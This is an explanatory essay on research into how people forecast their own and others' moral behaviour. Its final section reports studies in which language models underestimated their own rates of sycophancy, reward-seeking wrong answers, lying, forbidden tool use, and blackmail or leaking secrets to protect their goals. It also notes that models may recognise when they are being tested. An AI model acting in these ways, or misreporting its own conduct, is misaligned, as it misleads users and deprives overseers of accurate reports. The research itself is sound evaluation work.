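- Another 58 students built models of what would determine their own behavior and a roommate's, either on a Saturday night or after college. They gave most weight to intentions and desires for themselves, and to personality for the roommate.

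The last experiment supports Koehler and Poon's account of self-forecasts, but not the idea that people predict others' behavior by considering the circumstances. The students thought personality mattered most in predicting what a roommate would do.

The first experiment has only partly replicated. Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024) repeated it three times in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* When different people rated themselves and others, the difference averaged 0.36 standard deviations, a third of the original 1.08. When the researchers had 434 students rate both themselves and someone close to them, the two average ratings were the same, at 3.44.

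This makes it harder to explain the holier-than-thou effect by a belief in one's own freedom. Epley and Dunning's students also forecast both their own behavior and other people's, and a large gap remained. Chandrashekar and colleagues reason that people will correct a careless difference once they see the two answers side by side, but will keep a difference that comes from wanting to look good. If so, the gap in moral forecasts would come from that wish too. But a student who feels sure of their own good intentions and knows nothing of other people's could compare the two forecasts and see nothing to correct, so the gap could remain without that wish.

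Thinking of oneself as unpredictable wouldn't produce optimism by itself either. A person who believes they could do anything on Saturday has no reason to say there is a 90 percent chance they will help. To be optimistic, they must also believe that they will choose to do what they now intend.

People's belief in their own freedom also has limits. PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* describes work by Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin in which people thought that others had more control over their beliefs than they had over their own.

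### The spilled puzzle pieces

Emily Balcetis and David Dunning tested whether people notice how circumstances affect other people's behavior but not their own. They described a scene to students in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw puzzle pieces. The students estimated how likely they were to help pick up the pieces and what percentage of other students would. They made both estimates for a student alone with the assistant and for a student sitting in a group of three. The researchers then staged the accident for other students.

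Bibb Latané and John Darley showed around 1970 that people are less likely to help when others are present. Nobody is sure at first whether to do anything, so each person looks at the others, sees them sitting still and decides that help isn't needed.

| Situation | Self-forecast | Peer forecast | Actual | Self-error | Peer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% | +40 points | +22 points |
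| In a group | about 90% | 50% | 23% | +67 points | +27 points |

The students expected the group to have no effect on their own helping. They thought it would lower other people's helping by 22 points, close to the actual fall of 27.

The peer forecasts were still far too high, by 22 points for students on their own and 27 points for students in a group, compared with 13 points in the daffodil study. Forecasters expected more than twice as many people in the group to help as actually did. Someone who wanted help picking up spilled puzzle pieces could use these forecasts to choose correctly between a lone student and a group, but would get less help than expected.

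Reading two versions of a story that differed only in how many people were present may also have hinted to the students that the number mattered. Students who read only one version might not have thought about the group at all. But the students had this hint when predicting both their own behavior and other people's, and they used it only for other people.

Ignoring the group explains only part of the error in the self-forecasts, the increase from 40 points to 67. The 40-point error was there even when students were alone. They may have overlooked other pressures, such as being in a hurry or assuming that the assistant could manage, but the experiment didn't vary those.

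Jarrett (2012), in *Why we’re better at predicting other people’s behaviour than our own*, summarizes two more studies in which Balcetis and Dunning found the same pattern. In one, students watched a funny or a boring video and could then give part of their fee to charity. Those in a bad mood gave 23 percent less. In the other, students marked their own quiz and cheated more if they were anonymous. Forecasters expected mood and anonymity to affect other students, though less than they actually did, and expected neither to affect themselves. Jarrett adds that people overestimated their own altruism in all three studies. If that includes the quiz, these students made the opposite mistake to the Toronto students who expected to cheat more than others did.

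People can dismiss a helpful circumstance as easily as a harmful one. In the savings study, some students joined a program that required a progress report every two weeks. The program made them 10 or 11 percentage points more likely to reach their savings goal, which averaged about $5,000, but most students predicted that it wouldn't help them. Another group received $8 and could use some of it to buy a place in the program. The typical student was willing to pay at most $1, and the most common offer was nothing.

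| Change in the situation | Expected effect on oneself | Expected effect on others | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people present when the puzzle pieces spill | about 0 | −22 points | −27 points |
| Progress reports on savings | about 0 | +17 points | +10 or 11 points |

People overestimated how much the progress reports would help others, so they don't always underestimate how much circumstances affect other people. In both cases, though, their forecasts about others were much closer to the actual effect than their forecasts about themselves.

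In what Dunning calls "misguided exceptionalism," people understand the pressures that influence everyone else but exempt themselves. This describes the puzzle-piece study well but obedience less well, because people who imagined Milgram's experiment underestimated the pressure on others too. The difference may arise because people see a situation's effect on others only when they have watched something like it happen, and most students have seen a group ignore a dropped bag but few have seen anyone defy a scientist in a laboratory.

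### Candy on Mallorca

If people overestimate themselves because they think of themselves as free agents, the error should be smaller in cultures that emphasize individual freedom less. Psychologists call a culture individualist if it emphasizes independence and personal choice, and collectivist if it emphasizes social roles and obligations to a group.

*Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports four studies of how accurately people predict their own behavior and that of their peers. Three of them concerned dividing a reward, donating money and avoiding rude behavior. People from individualist cultures overestimated how well they would behave, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate about themselves. Both groups were roughly accurate about their peers.

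In one study Dunning describes, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many candies they would give to other children if someone asked, and how many the others would give on average. When someone did ask a week later, children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave on average as many as predicted.

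We would expect this result if the account is right, but the British and Spanish children at the school in Spain may have differed in other ways that could explain it besides their attitude to freedom. Some of the British children may have been far from home among strangers, while the Spanish children may have had friends there. The families may also have differed in wealth, or in how often they gave their children candy.

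The children also faced the real request only a week after making their forecast. Sherman found that some people change their behavior to match what they predicted. If the Spanish children felt more obliged to keep their word, they would have seemed to know themselves better when they were only more consistent. The researchers could have checked this by asking for candies from a second group who had made no forecast.

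Modesty could produce the same pattern, because people in some cultures avoid claiming to be better than others. A forecast that is modest out of politeness will look accurate whenever people behave less well than they would like to think. A cheating test like the one in Toronto could distinguish modesty from self-knowledge, because people there behaved better than they predicted. In such a test, modesty alone would make forecasts less accurate than the Toronto students' were, while real self-knowledge would make them more accurate.

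The fourth study avoids some of these problems. Balcetis and colleagues drew both collectivists and individualists from the same cultural group, and the collectivists were again more accurate. So the result can't come entirely from differences between countries, such as wealth or language. But researchers can't randomly assign people to be collectivists, and the more collectivist people within a country may still be more modest.

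Dividing the world into two kinds of culture is doubtful. Vignoles, Owe and colleagues argue in *Beyond the 'east-west' dichotomy* that research on culture and the self has relied too much on a few contrasts. The Mallorca study at least compared European children with each other, but calling Britain individualist and Spain collectivist still leaves out most of how the two countries differ.

If collectivists do predict themselves better, it may be because they pay more attention to circumstances, or because they care less about seeing themselves as unusually good. Balcetis and colleagues discuss motives of the second kind. A better test would be to repeat the puzzle-piece experiment with people from both kinds of culture. If collectivists know that circumstances affect them, their self-forecasts should fall when they imagine being in a group. If they are only less vain, their self-forecasts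 should be lower than other people's but stay the same whether they imagine being alone or in a group.

### Thinking about what could go wrong

An obvious remedy is to make people think about obstacles before they predict. Poon and colleagues tried this with the shoppers and the people they telephoned. Half the participants first rated how likely it was that project difficulties or other demands on their time would stop them from finishing. The rest made their forecast first.

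Considering obstacles didn't help. The shoppers' average forecast was 89 percent if they had considered obstacles and 92 percent if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the telephone survey, people who had considered obstacles were slightly more optimistic, at 69 percent compared with 64 percent for those who hadn't. Both groups' forecasts were 36 points too high. With 266 people followed up, considering obstacles could have removed a few points of error without the researchers noticing, but probably not more than about 11.

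People seem to know that obstacles can disrupt plans, but not whether their own plans will be disrupted. Participants in the telephone survey predicted how much obstacles and competing demands would get in their way, and three months later they rated how much these had. The average ratings barely rose, from 5.8 to 6.0 out of 10 for obstacles and from 6.3 to 6.5 for competing demands. But the correlation between a person's ratings before and after was only .23 for obstacles and .35 for competing demands.

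A sensible response to that uncertainty would be to trust one's intentions less. To test whether people do this, the researchers asked 266 students about giving blood in the next eight months. Some students first considered eight things that might prevent them, such as forgetting or being too busy, and eight that might help, such as a reminder or going with friends. They agreed more strongly that such things could stop them than did students who rated only that general idea (5.4 versus 4.7 on a nine-point scale). But their forecasts didn't fall, and they relied on their intentions as heavily as the other students did. Each extra point of intention raised the forecast by about 11 percentage points, so differences in intention could move it across most of the percentage scale.

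The blood donation experiment measured only forecasts, so it can't show how wrong they were. The remedy may also work better for other kinds of prediction. Poon and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Johanna Peetz, Roger Buehler and Anne Wilson in which drawing attention to obstacles did reduce optimism.

These findings seem to contradict the puzzle-piece experiment, in which students ignored an important circumstance. Poon and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results involve different kinds of circumstance. People can list obstacles such as being busy or running out of paint, and they already allow for these in their forecasts. They are much less likely to list "I'll see that nobody else is moving, so I'll stay in my chair." If so, asking people to think harder about obstacles will mostly remind them of ones they have already allowed for.

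Older people don't seem to be more cautious in their predictions either, despite having had more years to see their intentions fail. In the telephone survey, people aged 40 and over overestimated their chances by 38 points, compared with 33 for younger people, and they put just as much weight on their intentions.

Being in the situation changes how people think about it. In the 2008 paper "A Mile in Moccasins," Balcetis and Dunning found that people predicting who would give to charity treated it as a question of character and attitudes. Once they faced a chance to give money themselves, they emphasized circumstances more when explaining giving.

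This may be real learning, because a person who has just felt reluctant to part with their money knows something they didn't know before. It may also be an excuse, since someone who has kept the money would rather blame the circumstances than their own character. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask the same people to predict what they will do the next time someone asks for a donation. Their self-forecasts should fall if they have learned something about themselves, but they will probably expect to be generous next time if they have only found an excuse.

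## When forecasts about other people are right, and when they are not

People's forecasts about others range from almost exact to very wrong. Cornell students predicted the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma to within 3 percentage points, but Yale students were off by 64 points when they predicted how many people would defy Milgram's experimenter. Accuracy depends partly on what people base their forecasts on.

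People sometimes base their forecasts on behavior they have seen before, as students could if they were on campus for last year's flower sale. They also use themselves as a guide, which psychologists call social projection. *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness* (Critcher and Dunning, 2013) reports two studies in which students who expected to do something kind or selfish also thought other students were more likely to do it.

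Projecting your own reactions onto others is often sensible. Moore and Small, in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, give the example of a camper who has just used poison ivy as toilet paper. The camper should assume the others would react the same way and warn them.

But people who base their forecasts on a flattering view of themselves will probably overestimate others too. This may be why the Cornell students' forecasts about each other were mostly a little too high. Forecasts may also be too low if people project their temptations onto others instead of their conduct. For example, someone who wants to keep the whole $5 but expects to resist might assume that others feel the same temptation and give in.

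The psychologist Dale Miller argued in 1999 that most people believe others act mainly out of self-interest. Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, summarizes Miller's view of this belief as a "widely accepted pseudo-scientific folk theory."

### How selfish people think others are

In 1998 Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood, either for free or for $15, and how many of their peers would. The essay *Startling differences between humans* gives the results.

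| Offer | Said they would give blood | Thought their peers would |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 32% |
| $15 | 73% | 62% |

Payment raised the students' own willingness by 10 points, which could easily be due to chance, but they expected it to raise their peers' willingness by 30. Both large replications in *Self-interest Is Overestimated* found the same overestimate. People who scored high on a measure of concern for others also made this mistake.

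As in the replications, the forecast was compared with what other students said they would do. According to the essay, only about 3 percent of people actually donate blood, and 20 percent of the students in Koehler and Poon's study did. Neither figure comes from the students Miller and Ratner asked, but by either one, the forecast of 32 percent was too high, and the 63 percent who said they would donate was even further off.

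Even if the students were right that few of their peers would give blood for free, they could still have been wrong that $15 would double the number. The essay cites a meta-analysis that found no conclusive effect of paying donors, but notes that the studies weren't very good. So people probably do overestimate how much payment matters, but the evidence from real donations is weak.

Another part of the replications avoids this problem. Participants overestimated how much people's views on smoking policy depended on whether they smoked, by 0.75 standard deviations in the United States and 0.84 in Britain. An opinion survey measures opinions directly, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether people later act as they said they would. This is better evidence that people exaggerate how much self-interest influences others, though it concerns others' opinions rather than their behavior.

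Some researchers have compared forecasts with behavior and found that people were too cynical about others. Critcher and Dunning cite work by Detlef Fetchenhauer and Dunning in which people underestimated how many others would be trustworthy in an economic game. They also cite Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake, who found that people underestimate how likely others are to help when asked.

Critcher and Dunning suggest that forecasters don't appreciate the forces that restrain selfishness. This could explain why people are too cynical about requests for help, expecting too few to be granted, and too trusting about Milgram's experiment, expecting too much defiance. Refusing is awkward in both situations, and a forecaster who overlooks the awkwardness will make both errors.

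Epley and Dunning have since cited their 2000 paper on opposite sides of this question. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, cite it as evidence that people assume others are self-interested, while Critcher and Dunning cite it as a possible exception to the rule that people are too cynical. The percentages support Critcher and Dunning, since the students mostly expected slightly too much of each other. But people can predict others' actions well even if they have a low opinion of their motives. A student might expect 64 percent of players to cooperate, but think most of them will do it to look good.

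Cynicism can also survive because people seldom test it. According to the essay, if you always offer a reward, you never see what people would have done without one.

### One student or all students

People can forecast the behavior of a whole group or of one member, and the two forecasts should be the same number. If 48 of every 100 students are honest, a student picked at random has a 48 percent chance of being honest.

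Critcher and Dunning found that people answer differently when asked about a group than when asked about one randomly chosen member of it. They asked 91 Yale undergraduates about a supposed survey of academic honesty over the past month. Some estimated what percentage of the students in the survey had been honest, and others estimated the chance that one randomly chosen student, with the initials LB, had been honest. In another study, 307 Cornell students did the same for five selfless acts, such as giving up a bus seat to an elderly person, and five selfish ones, such as copying in an exam.

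| Behavior | Students in general | One random student |
|---|---|---|
| Academic honesty over a month | 48% | 62% |
| Selfless acts (average of five) | 28% | 36% |
| Selfish acts (average of five) | 23% | 26% |

People expected more kindness from one student than from students in general. Their expectations of selfishness differed only slightly, and that difference could be due to chance. *Thinking About Others versus Another* (2014), a review, reports that people are more charitable toward individuals in many other kinds of judgment and behavior.

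Critcher and Dunning propose that people think about conscience when they imagine one person and about social pressure when they imagine a group. To test the role of conscience, they made the good deeds less virtuous. They replaced the elderly bus passenger with a healthy 14-year-old, and a donation to Doctors Without Borders with one to the US Chamber of Commerce. The gap between people's more generous forecasts for a single student and their forecasts for a group shrank from 10 points to 3, although the evidence for the change was borderline.

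One study tested the role of social pressure by asking forecasters how likely players with $10 were to give a stranger only one cent. Forecasters expected players in general to be more selfish when anonymous, but anonymity made no clear difference to their forecasts about one particular player.

The wording of the question shifted forecasts of good behavior by 8 to 14 points, about as much as the largest error in forecasts about peers in Epley and Dunning's experiments. The students' forecasts about others in those experiments were already mostly too high. If Epley and Dunning had asked about one random student instead, the forecasts would probably have been higher, and people would have seemed worse at predicting others.

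The wording may also widen the gap between self-forecasts and peer forecasts. A self-forecast is always about one person, so comparing it with a forecast about a population mixes the difference between oneself and others with the difference between one person and many. The gap was between 17 and 27 points in the flower sale, dilemma and voting studies, and wording might account for a third or a half of that. Critcher and Dunning mention supporting evidence from a 1995 study by Mark Alicke and colleagues, in which people's claims to be better than others were much weaker when they compared themselves with a single person.

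### The forecasts next to the facts

The table lists the studies from earlier sections, from the rarest good conduct to the most common. All the figures are for good conduct, so the row on Milgram's experiment shows the percentage who refused to go to the end, and the rows on cheating show the percentage who were honest.

| Good conduct | Self-forecast | Peer forecast | Actual | Peer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
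| Helping with the puzzle pieces, in a group | about 90% | 50% | 23% | +27 points |
| Refusing to mislead other students (Amsterdam) | 96.4% | 81.2% | 23.5% | +58 points |
| Share of a $5 fee given to charity | 49% | 36% | 31% | +5 points |
| Defying Milgram's experimenter | not asked | 99% | 35% | +64 points |
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% | +13 points |
| Helping with the puzzle pieces, alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% | +22 points |
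| Cooperating in the dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% | +3 points |
| Voting (Dunning's figures) | 90% | 67% | 61% | +6 points |
| Voting (Dye's figures) | 84% | 67% | 68% | −1 point |
| Reporting honestly in a die game | not asked | 56% | 70% | −14 points |
| Not revealing answers in an arithmetic test | 68% | lower than for oneself | 94% | too low |

Some of these figures aren't strictly comparable. The Amsterdam peer forecast is the share of forecasters who thought the average student would not comply, so it isn't an average estimate. The numbers in the arithmetic row come from the Toronto students, but the result about peers comes from the later Canadian and American experiments.

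Forecasts about others were most accurate when about 60 to 70 percent of people behaved well. They were too low when more people did, and mostly too high when fewer did. This pattern suggests that people may have little insight into others and simply expect moderately good conduct from them, so their forecasts look accurate whenever actual conduct is moderately good.

We can test this by comparing the forecasters with an imaginary person who knows nothing about these situations and answers 60 percent every time. Across the ten rows with a number for peers, this person would be wrong by about 17 points on average, while the real forecasters were wrong by 21. Without the two rows about defying an experimenter, the real forecasters do a little better, with an average error of 11 points compared with 14. Answering 50 percent every time would have worked about as well, so the result doesn't depend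 on choosing 60.

So the forecasts are somewhat informative, but not very. Ten rows are too few to be sure, and they aren't a representative sample of real life. Milgram's experiments are famous because the results surprised people, and a study in which everyone guessed right would probably have attracted less attention.

A few results count against the explanation that people simply default to a moderate guess about others. The puzzle-piece forecasters correctly predicted that others would be less likely to help in a group, and they were nearly right about the size of the drop. The students who predicted how much of a $5 fee others would give away expected only 36 percent, well below a moderate guess. The forecasts of Critcher and Dunning's students also varied widely between acts. They thought that 54 percent of students would tell someone they had dropped something, but that only 8 percent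 would take money from a roommate's desk.

The obedience studies don't fit the idea that people cautiously guess somewhere in the middle. Forecasters were confident that almost everyone would defy the experimenter, when "about 60 percent" would have been a much better answer.

The pattern in the other rows doesn't require a fixed idea of how good people are, either. People who only partly know how common different acts are will tend to overestimate the rare ones and underestimate the common ones. Similarly, someone guessing the heights of strangers they can't see will underestimate the tall ones and overestimate the short ones, without any theory about height.

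### Knowing less about other people

Moore and Small found that people think they are above average at easy tasks and below average at hard ones. They attribute this to a tendency to estimate performance too close to the middle, which is stronger when people judge others because they know less about others than about themselves.

In one experiment, 255 people took an easy or hard ten-question trivia quiz, then estimated their own score and another person's.

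| Quiz | Actual average | Estimate for oneself | Estimate for the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Hard | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

In another experiment, participants compared two strangers after seeing the completed quiz of only one. On the easy quiz, they gave that stranger about 9.5 points and the other between 8.3 and 8.8, so the effect doesn't require a judgment about oneself.

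Moore and Small apply the same reasoning to honesty. Most people tell the truth most of the time, and each person knows this about themselves but can't be sure it's true of others. If 90 percent of passengers on a train line buy tickets, a passenger who always buys one but doesn't know what the others do might guess that only 75 percent do. Nearly all the passengers could then believe they were more honest than average without being vain. The die game fits this explanation, since about 70 percent of people were honest but forecasters expected only 56 percent to be.

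For good deeds that most people don't do, the theory instead predicts that people who know themselves well should expect less of themselves than of others, as they did after the hard quiz. Few students in a group helped with the puzzle pieces, but forecasters expected far more of themselves than of others, which the theory can't explain. If no one had counted how many students helped, the same forecasts could have come from helpful people who were unsure about everyone else.

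The theory may still explain the forecasts about others. Suppose people start from what they expect of themselves and, because they know little about others, move most of the way toward a noncommittal 50 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, they expected 84 percent of themselves:

0.4 × 84 + 0.6 × 50 = 64 percent

That is exactly what they predicted for others, and 61 percent cooperated. The weight of 0.4 is chosen to fit this case, but it also gives 66 percent for Dunning's voting study, where people predicted that 67 percent would vote and 61 percent did. People could therefore predict others' behavior fairly accurately without knowing anything about them, because their caution about strangers offsets their optimism about themselves.

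But the same formula gives 66 percent for the puzzle-piece group, and forecasters predicted 50 percent, so they must have known something about groups that the formula leaves out.

### How much moral superiority is unjustified

The same kind of caution could explain part of the gap in ratings of character. People rated their own honesty at 5.93, for example, and the average person's at 4.44. Tappin and McKay tried to separate out the part of the gap that reasonable caution can justify.

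In one study, 270 people online rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, ten each for morality, competence and sociability. The researchers then measured how closely each person's self-ratings matched everyone else's. If people are very alike, our own ratings are a good guide to the average person, and we have little reason to rate that person much lower than ourselves. It makes sense to place the average person nearer the middle if people differ a lot.

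The similarity was 0.85 for moral traits, 0.73 for competence and 0.52 for sociability, on a scale where 1 would mean that we could expect the average person to be just like us. Tappin and McKay then calculated the self-rating that would have justified each rating of the average person, and counted any self-rating beyond that as unjustified to the extent of the excess.

The next table applies this method to their published averages, so the results are approximate. For each group of traits, the total is how much higher people rated themselves on good traits than on bad ones, minus the same difference in their ratings of the average person. Totals are in points on the seven-point scale.

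| Traits | Total self-enhancement | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral (such as honest, fair, disloyal) | 2.91 | 0.18 | 2.73 |
| Competence (such as hard-working, lazy) | 2.47 | 0.35 | 2.12 |
| Sociability (such as warm, rude) | 1.37 | 1.29 | 0.08 |

By this estimate, caution justifies only about 6 percent of people's claimed moral superiority, but almost all of their claimed superiority in sociability. People even rated themselves less "sociable" than the average person. Tappin and McKay report that virtually everyone in the study inflated their moral qualities without justification, and did so more than for the other traits. The amount of inflation was unrelated to self-esteem, which doesn't fit well with the theory that people flatter themselves because it makes them feel good.

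"Unjustified" has a limited meaning here, because the method compares people's opinion of the average person with other people's self-ratings, not with anyone's behavior. Moral self-ratings are so similar largely because nearly everyone gives themselves high marks. If those marks are fair, people are too harsh on others. But if they are too high, the average person may well deserve a 4.44 for honesty, and people misjudge only themselves.

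Tappin and McKay chose to treat the excess as people overrating themselves. The Psychologist, reporting the same study, describes it as "downplaying other people's moral qualities" and suggests that distrusting strangers may once have been safer. The ratings fit both interpretations. The experiments on helping, cooperating and voting favor Tappin and McKay's interpretation, while the die game favors The Psychologist's.

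### Less evil or holier

Klein and Epley reported in *Maybe holier, but definitely less evil, than you* (2016) that people believe they are less evil than others more reliably than they believe they are holier.

Their 2017 paper tested this further. According to its abstract, people were less likely to infer bad character from their own unethical behavior than from someone else's. They also thought they would feel worse than others after acting unethically, and that they were less capable than others of extreme wrongdoing.

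Klein and Epley think this happens because people judge themselves by their good intentions and others by their actions. Someone who forgets to call a friend on the friend's birthday knows they meant to, but when a friend forgets to call them, they notice only that the friend didn't call. When someone does a good deed, the intention usually matches the action, so the double standard makes less difference.

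Other evidence on this asymmetry is mixed. Chicago Booth's press release, *"Holier than thou" or less evil than you?*, mentions a survey in which the vast majority of respondents thought they were more likely to go to heaven than several celebrities, including Mother Teresa. Few respondents can have thought they had done more for the poor than she had, so perhaps they were thinking of how little they had sinned.

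But the asymmetry doesn't appear in Tappin and McKay's ratings. On average, people rated themselves 1.48 points higher than others on the five good moral traits and 1.43 points lower on the five bad ones. This may be because the good traits on the list are partly about avoiding harm. Being honest mainly means not lying, and being fair means not cheating.

The gap between self-forecasts and peer forecasts isn't clearly wider for harmful acts either. It was 15 points in Amsterdam, where the harmful act was misleading other students, and ranged from 13 to 40 points for the good deeds in the table. But 96 percent of the Amsterdam forecasters said they wouldn't comply, so higher self-forecasts could have widened the gap there by at most 4 points.

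### Whether people believe their own forecasts

Most of these explanations assume that people mean what they say about themselves. Some people may not, such as the infrequent voters who told a caller they would vote in a primary.

Researchers could check by paying people for accurate forecasts or by making the forecasts anonymous, but nobody seems to have done either for giving, helping or voting. The nearest evidence comes from a field experiment with smokers. *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* inferred people's beliefs about their future smoking from how much they would pay for a reward they would receive only if they abstained, since a smoker who expects to fail has no reason to pay much for it.

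*Estimating Biased Beliefs in Smoking Cessation*, an abstract of the same research, reports that even with money at stake, smokers thought they were nearly twice as likely to abstain as they actually were. The error was similar whether the reward was large or small. Like the students who undervalued the savings program, the smokers didn't expect a month-long program to help them abstain later, although it did.

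This is good evidence that people can sincerely overestimate their own willpower. It doesn't show that they are sincere when they overestimate their generosity, because a student who expects to give nothing to charity has more to be ashamed of, and so more reason to hide it, than a smoker who expects to relapse.

Moore and Small also had participants divide $4 between a bet that they had beaten the other person on the quiz and a bet that they had lost. They put an average of $2.63 on winning after the easy quiz, but $1.89 after the hard one. So they believed what they said about how they compared with others, at least for trivia.

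Paying people for accurate forecasts of their own moral behavior can change that behavior. A student who predicts that they will help, and will earn $5 if they are right, has an extra reason to help. Payment also did not make people candid in the *Honest Lies* experiment, where most participants gave up some money to appear honest.

Anonymous predictions would provide a cleaner test. Researchers could ask half of a class to predict on unsigned slips whether they will buy a daffodil, and the other half to sign theirs. If 83 percent of the students who signed predicted that they would buy one, but only 50 percent of those who didn't sign did, most of the error in the original study would have come from students trying to impress the researchers. If the percentages were the same, the students would not have been trying to impress the researchers, though they might still have wanted to think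 well of themselves.

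## Language models predicting their own conduct

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a conversation. A company that builds on a model might want to ask it whether it would lie under pressure or give in to a user who is wrong, and to rely on the answer. Researchers have started comparing such answers with how the models behave.

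Researchers adapt the human comparison to language models in three steps. They put a model in a situation many times and count how often it shows the behavior being studied. In a separate conversation, they ask the model how often it would behave that way. They then ask how often capable AI systems in general would do so. This generic-agent question replaces the peer forecast.

Models are in some ways easier to test than people. A student faces a particular Daffodil Day only once, so nobody can check whether that student had a 60 percent chance of buying a flower. A model can face the same situation 20 times. And if it starts the next conversation with no record of its forecast, the forecast can't change its behavior the way forecasts did in Sherman's experiments.

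Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviors and then tested those behaviors. When both parts were in the same conversation, answers about risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others correlated 0.40 with behavior on average, about as well as people's intentions predict what they do. When the parts were in separate conversations, the correlation for giving in to others disappeared. Much of the models' apparent self-knowledge about that behavior had come from acting in line with an earlier answer that was still in the conversation.

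### Abandoning a correct answer

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the comparison on nine behavioral tests and twelve model entries. Six are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without brief reasoning before answering.

One test measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model answers a multiple-choice exam question, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. The researchers used 20 questions in each of 57 subjects and calculated how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They kept 23 subjects for the final test.

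For each subject, the researchers also asked the model in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered 0 every time, but it did give in, and more often in some subjects than in others. When the researchers showed it the exact questions and had it predict its response to each, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behavior. How often the other models gave in, on average, was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37.

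The correlation measures discrimination, which here means how well a single model's forecasts separate the situations where it behaves badly from those where it doesn't. In the voting study, it meant how well forecasts separated voters from nonvoters. As with the office workers at the blood drive, forecasts can be too high or too low overall and still have a perfect correlation. Blandfort and Pawar give a score of 0 to a model that makes the same forecast for every subject, since its forecasts don't distinguish between them.

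They use signed bias, the average forecast minus the average measured rate, to measure whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. This is the same quantity as self-error, so for harmful behavior a negative value means the models predicted they would behave better than they did.

### How flattering the forecasts are

The table shows the results when the models saw only a description of the situation. Both error columns compare the forecast with the model's own measured rate, in percentage points. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by a point from those calculated from the columns beside them.

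| Behavior | Error in self-forecast | Error in generic-agent answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pushback | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Picking an answer it thinks is wrong because it scores more points | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Making airline bookings that company policy forbids | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
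| Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die to protect its goals | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Handing a customer over to a human | −38 | −11 | −27 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 | +7 |
| Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race | −2 | −5 | +3 |

Across all nine tests, the models understated their measured rates by an average of 19 percentage points. In the first six rows, where a high rate is clearly harmful, the self-forecasts were 15 percentage points lower than answers to the generic-agent question, with a 95 percent interval from 11 to 19 points.

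On exam questions, where a high score is flattering, the models forecast higher scores for themselves than for AI in general, so they weren't simply giving low numbers about themselves. In the discrimination test, they forecast the difference between two groups of applicants, and neither direction is flattering. Those forecasts changed little depending on whether the question was about the model itself or AI in general.

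A simple average of the first six rows gives an error of −22 points for the models' predictions about themselves and −7 for their predictions about AI systems in general. The ratio is similar to that in the flower sale, where students' error about their peers was also about a third of their error about themselves. But the −7 includes errors that offset each other. The models greatly overestimated how often AI systems would pick a wrong answer for points, and underestimated lying, blackmail and misuse of tools. Without the wrong-answer row, the averages are −26 and −14.

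Asking a model about AI in general, rather than about itself, removes much of its tendency to overestimate good behavior but doesn't make a typical forecast more accurate. Across all nine tests, the typical self-forecast was off by 25 points, whether too high or too low, and the typical forecast for a generic agent was off by 27.

The generic-agent question is also an imperfect test of how well models predict their peers. Blandfort and Pawar compared the answers with the rates of the models they tested, but nobody has measured how "capable AI agents in general" behave. Comparing averages this way is reasonable if the twelve entries are typical of such agents. However, half of them are small or mid-sized models, so an answer that doesn't match their rates may still be accurate for more capable models.

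The researchers also left out cases in which a model's behavior never varied, because a correlation can't be calculated without variation. In nine of these cases, the model never did the harmful thing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for example, never blackmailed anyone, leaked secrets or let anyone die in that test. If the self-forecasts in those nine cases were all zero, they were exactly right, and including them would reduce the average understatement from 19 points to about 17, and from 42 points to about 32 for the forbidden tools. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether such models are well behaved or had recognized that they were being tested.

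Blandfort and Pawar decided in advance to test whether the models' self-forecasts would be too low, and found that they were. They added the comparison between the models' forecasts about themselves and about AI in general after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. Still, the models forecast less harm from themselves than from AI in general in all six harmful tests, and did so again when shown the exact test material.

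Seeing the material reversed one of the errors, however. The models then overestimated their own rate of lying by 15 points, and they predicted that AI in general would lie at a rate 28 points above the models' actual rate. The people in the cheating experiments also overestimated their own cheating and expected even more from others.

### A policy instead of a frequency

Self-forecasts are low partly because models often answer "how often would you?" as if the question were "should you?" In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 percent of self-forecasts were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of forecasts when the researchers changed only the subject of the question to AI in general. In its written reasoning, a model asked about itself would state that it would not do such a thing, but when asked about AI in general, it would consider how a typical assistant reacts to a confident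 user.

Yes-or-no questions in human studies have a similar problem, because someone with a 60 percent chance of doing a good deed may just say yes. The researchers asked the models for a number out of 100, but many of the answers amount to a simple no.

Models underestimate their own misconduct even more when it is named. When Blandfort and Pawar told models exactly how the test for picking wrong answers worked, one Gemini model's average forecast for itself fell from 75 percent to 0, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 44 percent to 8. The description gave the models more information about the test, but it also made the behavior sound worse.

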